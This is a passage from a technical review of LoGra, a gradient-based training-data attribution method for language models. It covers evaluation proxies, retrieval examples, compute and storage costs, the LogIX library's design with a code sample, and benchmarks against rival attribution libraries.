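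The tail-patch score also differs from influence because it measures the effect of training a finished model on an example once more, whereas influence concerns a model that never saw the example. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the gain in the query's log-probability is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. The score therefore favours methods that search for similar gradients. On GPT-2, tail-patch scores and LDS rose together almost linearly across methods, except for representation similarity. This makes the score a reasonable way to rank gradient methods against each other, but a weaker way to compare them with other kinds of methods.

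Heo and colleagues used agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC as another substitute. For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they ranked 1,000 candidate training examples for each of 100 queries and compared each compressed ranking with EK-FAC's. They measured agreement by rank correlation over all candidates and by NDCG@20, which reflects the overlap between the two top-20 lists and gives more weight to higher places. EOGP agreed with EK-FAC more closely than the other compression methods did, especially when storage was limited.

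The evidence for this proxy comes from GPT-2, where Heo and colleagues could also measure LDS. Across 28 combinations of method and storage budget, LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with NDCG@20 and 0.84 with overall agreement. These correlations are strong but come from one small model, and nobody has checked them at 32 billion parameters. EK-FAC predicts the effects of retraining imperfectly, and the proxy would penalise a method that improved on it. Ranking 1,000 candidates is also much easier than searching through millions.

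EOGP may also have an unfair advantage, because it is built from the same EK-FAC statistics that serve as the standard. To test this, Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC curvature on the 7B model. EOGP still did better, and LoGra generally did worse than with its own projected curvature, so shared curvature cannot explain the whole difference. But EOGP also takes its initial directions from EK-FAC's eigenvectors, and the test does not remove that advantage.

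### Facts with a known source

Yu and colleagues avoided retraining by teaching a model facts that it could have learned from only one place. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented material and checked whether each method ranked the documents that state a fact above all others. One task introduced new functions that always return a fixed value, and the other used made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. They measured recall, which is the fraction of the N documents teaching a fact that appear in the top N.

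LoGra did poorly. On the function task, its recall stayed below 0.35 regardless of how many documents taught each fact, and no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. EK-FAC's recall on the functions fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50, while TRAK's fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. BM25, a standard text-search formula that doesn't use the model, did well throughout. The invented names made text matching unusually easy, but the gradient methods still failed to find documents that contained those names.

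Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to two common choices, both of which LoGra makes. One is to combine all the tokens of a document into a single gradient, although only a few tokens express the fact. The other is to use the ordinary loss, whose gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. As a result, the tokens that express a fact contribute almost nothing to the gradient once the model has learned the fact well. Switching to log-odds, which removes this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six gradient methods.

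The change of loss should be easy in LoGra, because it only rescales each token's output gradient. Selecting tokens is harder, because LoGra adds up the tokens' gradients before it stores anything. It would have to store a vector for every token or recompute those vectors for each query.

In *Under the Influence*, success also depended heavily on what the method had to find. With projected EK-FAC scores, precision among the ten highest-ranked results ranged from about 37% to 90% across four grammatical phenomena.

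### Reading the retrieved documents

The original evidence of LoGra's accuracy on the models that made it known consists of examples. Choe and colleagues generated text with Llama3-8B-Instruct, GPT2-XL and Pythia-1.4B, then looked at the highest-scoring documents in a billion-token sample of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They expected this sample to overlap with each model's training data. That is only an assumption for Llama 3, so some of the retrieved pages may not have been in its training set.

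Plain influence scores often rank outlier documents with very large gradients at the top. Choe and colleagues therefore used l-RelatIF, which divides each score by the square root of the document's self-influence, g_trᵀ H⁻¹ g_tr. Suppose one document has an influence of 10 and a self-influence of 400, and another has 6 and 100. The normalised scores are 10/20 = 0.5 and 6/10 = 0.6, so the second document now ranks higher. Normalising helps find documents that are specifically related to a query. However, a document with a large gradient may have a large effect on the model, and the normalised score no longer estimates that effect.

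Some of the matches were close. When Llama 3 described a product for manipulating dreams, the top document was a scientific article about inducing lucid dreams. But when it wrote a tweet about environmental damage, the top document was a page about a safe-driving contest in Seattle. Failures were most common with Pythia. Its answer about American healthcare ended in a garbled web address, and two of the top three documents were mostly image links. Choe and colleagues suspect that the address dominated the query's gradient.

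The paper offers three possible explanations for such failures. An incoherent output may have a gradient that carries little meaning, the billion-token sample may contain nothing similar, or the document may have helped the model in ways that people cannot see. The first fits Pythia's web address but not Llama's tweet, which was coherent. The second is hard to believe for a topic as common as the environment. The third could be true, but without retraining there is no way to tell a hidden influence from a wrong score.

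Compression error is another possible cause. Li and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the relevance of the top document for 1,000 queries per model on a scale from 1 to 5. LoGra averaged 2.49 on OLMo-3-7B and 2.24 on Apertus-70B, compared with 3.04 and 2.91 for LoRIF. For one query about group theory, LoGra retrieved a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF found a problem about matrices. Since LoRIF's main benefit is that it allows a longer projection, some of LoGra's odd results probably come from using too few numbers per document.

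Resemblance is a useful sanity check, because random scores would rarely connect a dream product with an article on lucid dreams. But it is not evidence that the article shaped the answer, because a text-search engine could find the same article without access to the model.

LoGra's top documents may also resemble the model's output in form. When Llama 3 wrote a comic strip about a software engineer, the top documents were scenes of dialogue from fan fiction. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of form and content separately. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or a choice of four letters, and compared the gradients. Different tasks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, while the same task in different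 kinds of format had a similarity near zero. They found the same tendency in data that LESS had selected for fine-tuning. For a multiple-choice benchmark, the share of examples with letter answers was 3.7 times as high in the selected data as in the full pool. Kim and colleagues studied only fine-tuning examples, used no curvature matrix, and regard the influence of pretraining documents as a separate question. Nobody has run the same controlled test on LoGra's scores.

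## Measured cost and the LogIX library

Choe and colleagues measured the computing resources LoGra used on Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a billion tokens of OpenWebText as training data and one 80 GB A100 GPU. EK-FAC was the only other method they could run at this scale. In the results below from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, a pair is one training sequence scored against one query.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra, small batches | LoGra, large batches |
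|---|---|---|---|
| Logging: sequences per batch | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Logging: tokens per second | 1,740, then 419 | 3,430 | 4,696 |
| Logging: GPU memory | 71 GB, then 80 GB | 23 GB | 79 GB |
| Disk storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |
| Query phase: training sequences per batch | 4 | 256 | 256 |
| Query phase: queries per batch | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| Query phase: pairs per second | 12.2 | 1,599.6 | 79,003.9 |
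| Query phase: GPU memory | 75 GB | 14 GB | 15 GB |

EK-FAC has two logging speeds because it first fits the matrices A and S, then the corrected eigenvalues. EK-FAC stores only its approximation of the curvature, while LoGra also stores a projected gradient for every training sequence, so LoGra needs about 40 times as much disk space. The billion tokens make about two million sequences, so each projected gradient takes up about 1.8 MB, compared with 16 GB for a full gradient in half precision.

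Choe and colleagues argue that this is a good trade because disk space is much cheaper than computing time. They estimate that a terabyte of storage on Amazon's cloud costs about $0.03 an hour and an A100 about $4. At those prices, storing LoGra's 3.5 TB costs about $2.50 a day, while running one A100 costs $96 a day.

The LoGra paper reports a fivefold reduction in GPU memory relative to EK-FAC, but this applies only to the query phase. In that phase, EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients and so has to keep the model on the GPU, while LoGra reads stored vectors. During logging, LoGra's fastest setting fills the GPU's memory.

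### The 6,500-fold speedup

The best-known figure from these measurements is a speedup of up to 6,500 times, which *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* still gives in the abstract of its 2025 conference version. It compares LoGra processing 256 queries at a time, at 79,003.9 pairs per second, with EK-FAC processing four at a time, at 12.2 pairs per second. When both process four queries at a time, LoGra is about 131 times as fast.

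The remaining factor of 49 comes from sharing each disk read among more queries. At the reported rates, LoGra takes about 1.4 hours to score the whole dataset against four queries and about 1.8 hours for 256. It reads the same 3.5 TB either way, and the GPU computes most of the extra scores while data is still loading. This helps only users who have many queries to run at once.

The 6,500-fold figure also leaves out logging. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours for 256 queries. LoGra needs under 2 hours, but only after about 59 hours of logging. Counting both phases, LoGra is about 185 times as fast for the first 256 queries. For only four queries, LoGra would take about 60 hours and EK-FAC about 180, so LoGra would be about three times as fast. These totals leave out the time to fit EK-FAC, which needs only a sample of the data. LoGra's advantage grows with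 each new batch of queries because it doesn't repeat the logging.

LoGra still compares each query with every stored gradient, so the compute and storage it needs grow with the corpus. Llama 3's pretraining data has about 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times as many as the test used. At the same rates, logging it would take almost 900,000 GPU hours and 52 petabytes of disk, and each batch of 256 queries would take about 26,000 GPU hours. Choe and colleagues suggest a smaller next step, a dataset of over 100 billion tokens with a petabyte of storage.

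### EK-FAC without query batching

The EK-FAC baseline may also have been slower than necessary. Grosse and colleagues had already used query batching to let hundreds of queries share one pass over the training data. Choe and colleagues don't mention this technique, and their batch of four queries suggests that they didn't use it.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, query batching stores a rank-32 approximation with 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers, 64 times fewer than the full query gradient. By a rough calculation, the memory that holds four full query gradients could hold 256 compressed ones. At the measured speed, one pass over the training data takes about 180 hours.

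The extra dot products would slow this pass down. For a 512-token sequence, comparing the layer's gradient with 256 compressed queries takes about 34 billion multiplications, while the forward and backward passes take about 26 billion. The total for 256 queries would then be between 180 and 420 hours, instead of 11,300. LoGra would be three to seven times as fast for the first batch, including logging, and roughly 100 to 240 times as fast for each later batch.

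Query batching has worked on models of this size. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used it with EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, because only one pass over the 5 million documents was feasible. In a test on a smaller fine-tuned model with 4,656 training examples, scores computed with this approximation and a further simplified curvature matrix had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 with those from EK-FAC without either.

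*Under the Influence* reports less reassuring results. It compared query batching with two methods that store projected gradients, using 16 pairs of queries for each of four grammatical phenomena. The rank correlation between the batched and projected scores was only 0.20 to 0.75. However, both kinds of score are approximations, so the disagreement doesn't show which is inaccurate. The test also used the difference between a training sentence's influence on a correct query and on an incorrect one, which may magnify small errors. Query batching was never the most precise method at finding relevant sentences, but it trailed the best by at most 6 percentage points.

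### TRAK's memory failure

Choe and colleagues report that TRAK ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, which they attribute to the size of its projection matrix. But TRAK's software avoids storing the full matrix. Choe and colleagues note that it uses a custom GPU routine for this, and in the GraSS paper, Hu and colleagues describe a structured random transform in TRAK's official code that serves the same purpose.

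The more likely cause is the full gradients, which TRAK must compute before projecting them. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, four of them take 64 GB in half precision, and the model's weights take another 16 GB, which fills an A100. A batch of one should fit, though it would use the GPU inefficiently. Yu and colleagues have since reported TRAK results for a 4-billion-parameter model, so the method can run at that scale in at least some settings. The failure is therefore weak evidence about TRAK's limits.

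### Faster compression with GraSS

LoGra's own compression step also leaves room for improvement. Its dense random matrices take about 524,000 multiplications per token in the example layer. Hu and colleagues replace most of this arithmetic with random selection. The version of GraSS for linear layers, FactGraSS, works in three steps:

1. It keeps a random 128 entries of the input vector and 128 of the output gradient, and ignores the rest.
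2. It multiplies the two short vectors together and sums over tokens, which gives a matrix of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers.
3. It adds each of these numbers, with a random sign, to one of 4,096 totals. The totals are the stored vector.

The second step needs only 16,384 multiplications per token. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one H200 GPU, FactGraSS compressed 73,811 tokens per second, about 2.7 times as many as LoGra's 26,863. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in operations, partly because GPUs run dense matrix multiplication very efficiently.

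FactGraSS made the whole logging pass only about 17% faster, because compression accounts for roughly a quarter of LoGra's logging time. The rest goes mainly to running the model forward and backward and saving the results. Even instant compression would speed up logging by less than 40%. FactGraSS also stores as many numbers as LoGra, so unlike LoRIF and EOGP, it doesn't reduce the disk space needed.

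FactGraSS and LoGra were about equally accurate. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 4,096 numbers per layer, the LDS was 0.236 for FactGraSS and 0.234 for LoGra. With 256 numbers per layer, LoGra was slightly ahead, at 0.119 against 0.113. Surprisingly, keeping 64 random entries of each vector, with no projection, gave an LDS of 0.239 at 4,096 numbers per layer. Hu and colleagues do not have a theoretical explanation for this. At 1,024 numbers per layer, random selection did clearly worse than LoGra (0.148 against 0.182), so its accuracy seems to depend on keeping enough entries.

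### How LogIX works

LogIX is a Python library for PyTorch. Training code already computes the gradients that attribution needs, so Choe and colleagues designed LogIX to record them while the user's existing training code runs.

LogIX records data from a model using hooks, functions that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen layer runs forward or backward. A context manager, the object behind Python's `with` statement, turns the recording on for a batch and labels the results with the documents they came from. The following example adapts the code in the paper and on LogIX's project page. `summed_loss` stands for the user's own loss function.

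```python
run = logix.init(project="demo")
run.watch(model, name_filter=["mlp"], type_filter=[nn.Linear])
run.add_lora()                              # add LoGra's side branches
run.setup({"grad": ["log", "covariance"]})  # gradients and curvature
run.save(True)                              # write gradients to disk

# Logging phase
for batch in train_loader:
    with run(data_id=batch["input_ids"], mask=batch["attention_mask"]):
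        model.zero_grad()
        summed_loss(model, batch).backward()  # hooks record here
run.finalize()

# Query phase
run.setup({"grad": ["log"]})                # gradients only
stored = run.build_log_dataloader()
with run(data_id=query["input_ids"], mask=query["attention_mask"]):
    model.zero_grad()
    summed_loss(model, query).backward()
scores = run.influence.compute_influence_all(run.get_log(), stored)
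```

The loop has no optimizer step, so the model's weights don't change. The loss is a sum over tokens, because an average over a batch would make a document's gradient depend on the other documents in the same batch. The "covariance" option computes LoGra's curvature matrix. Users of Hugging Face's Trainer or PyTorch Lightning can instead patch their trainer and call `extract_log` in place of the usual training command.

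Much of the engineering concerns disk access, because the stored gradients are usually too large for main memory. LogIX uses memory-mapped files, which a program can read like ordinary arrays in memory, and which avoid an extra copy inside the operating system. Every query needs all the training gradients, so LogIX can read them in order, which is faster than jumping around the file.

LogIX also overlaps disk access with computation. During logging, a separate process saves one batch while the GPU works on the next. During the query phase, the program loads the next batch of gradients while it scores the current one. Because of this overlap, adding queries took little extra time in the cost measurements. Choe and colleagues considered including a specialised vector database but left it out to keep the library flexible for research.

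With 4,096 numbers per layer, each curvature matrix takes 67 MB at four bytes per entry, so the matrices for a model with a hundred such layers take up 6.7 GB of GPU memory. LogIX can keep them in main memory instead and move each one to the GPU only when its layer runs, though the transfers may slow down logging.

LogIX is free to use and modify under the Apache 2.0 licence. In November 2025, its project page still described it as under active development, though such notices are often out of date. The library was still usable in 2026, when a competing library's developers ran it in their benchmarks.

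### Kronfluence, Bergson and dattri-LLM

Three other libraries cover similar ground. One of them, Kronfluence, implements K-FAC and EK-FAC with full-size gradients. Like LogIX, it has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to PyPI. Its documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, suggests LogIX to users with larger models or many queries.

Bergson can store projected or full gradients and lets users choose between several curvature matrices. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists K-FAC, EK-FAC and gradient autocorrelation. Gradient autocorrelation is the closest to LoGra's approach because it is the average outer product of the gradients.

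The newest of the three is dattri-LLM, from September 2026. It also uses hooks and a context manager, but it can record gradients during an ordinary training run as well as from a finished model. To save computation, it can either keep a layer's input and output-gradient vectors separate or multiply them into a matrix, and both represent the gradient exactly. For the example layer, the separate vectors take less space if the document has fewer than 2,048 tokens. After a projection to 64 × 64, the limit falls to 32 tokens, so the matrix is nearly always smaller. The library estimates the number of operations for each method and uses the one that needs fewer.

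Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared all four libraries on Qwen models. They scored 512 training sequences against one query on four H200 GPUs, and measured memory separately with one sequence per batch on a single GPU. The results for K-FAC on the 3-billion-parameter model were:

| Library | Curvature | Sequences per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | projected | 120 | 12.9 GB |
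| LogIX | projected | 31.5 | 8.2 GB |
| Kronfluence | full-size | 1.3 | 61.8 GB |
| Bergson | full-size | 1.2 | 90.8 GB |

dattri-LLM had 3.8 times LogIX's throughput, averaged over K-FAC and EK-FAC and over models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The gap narrowed as models grew, from more than sixfold at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.7-fold for K-FAC and 2.3-fold for EK-FAC at 32 billion, where running the model takes up more of the time. LogIX also used about 40% less memory than dattri-LLM at that size.

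The benchmark is weak evidence of how LogIX performs in its intended use. The smallest model took under two seconds with dattri-LLM, so fixed overheads could have a large effect. The benchmark also used a single query, which gains nothing from stored gradients, and tested K-FAC and EK-FAC on projected gradients, whereas LoGra computes the projected curvature directly. In a second test, on a 410-million-parameter model with equal batch sizes, dattri-LLM was 1.6 to 2.5 times as fast as LogIX on these methods. Both libraries took almost the same time for 16 queries as for one.

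Sources disagree about whether LogIX can handle models too large for one GPU. PyTorch's standard tool for such models is FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel), which splits a model's weights across GPUs, while the simpler DDP (DistributedDataParallel) puts a full copy on each. LogIX's project page lists both as supported, but Liu and colleagues state that the library works with DDP and not FSDP. They therefore ran LogIX with a full copy of the model on each GPU and have no LogIX results for models with 72 or 110 billion parameters.

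Both accounts could be partly right, because PyTorch hooks behave differently under FSDP and support may depend on the version or settings. FSDP support is therefore worth testing before relying on it. Any limit would apply to LogIX and not to LoGra itself, which Li and colleagues ran on a 70-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues also measured how two-sided projection affects accuracy by running EK-FAC with and without it. They trained three existing language models a little further on 512 short sequences, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. On OLMo-3-7B, full-size EK-FAC took 3,444 seconds to score 64 queries, and its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects of leaving sequences out. Projecting to 64 × 64 numbers per layer cut the time to 126 seconds, making it 27 times as fast, but lowered the correlation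 by about a quarter, to 0.30. On GPT-2, the projected version was slightly more accurate (0.70 against 0.66), so the loss may grow with the size of the model.

AdamW-influence did better than both. It follows an example's effect through the later steps of training and accounts for the behaviour of the AdamW optimizer. Using a random selection of gradient entries, it reached a correlation of 0.63 on OLMo-3-7B in 170 seconds. But it needs records from the training run, which lasted only 16 steps in this test. LoGra needs only the finished model, so it also works on models whose developers kept no such records.
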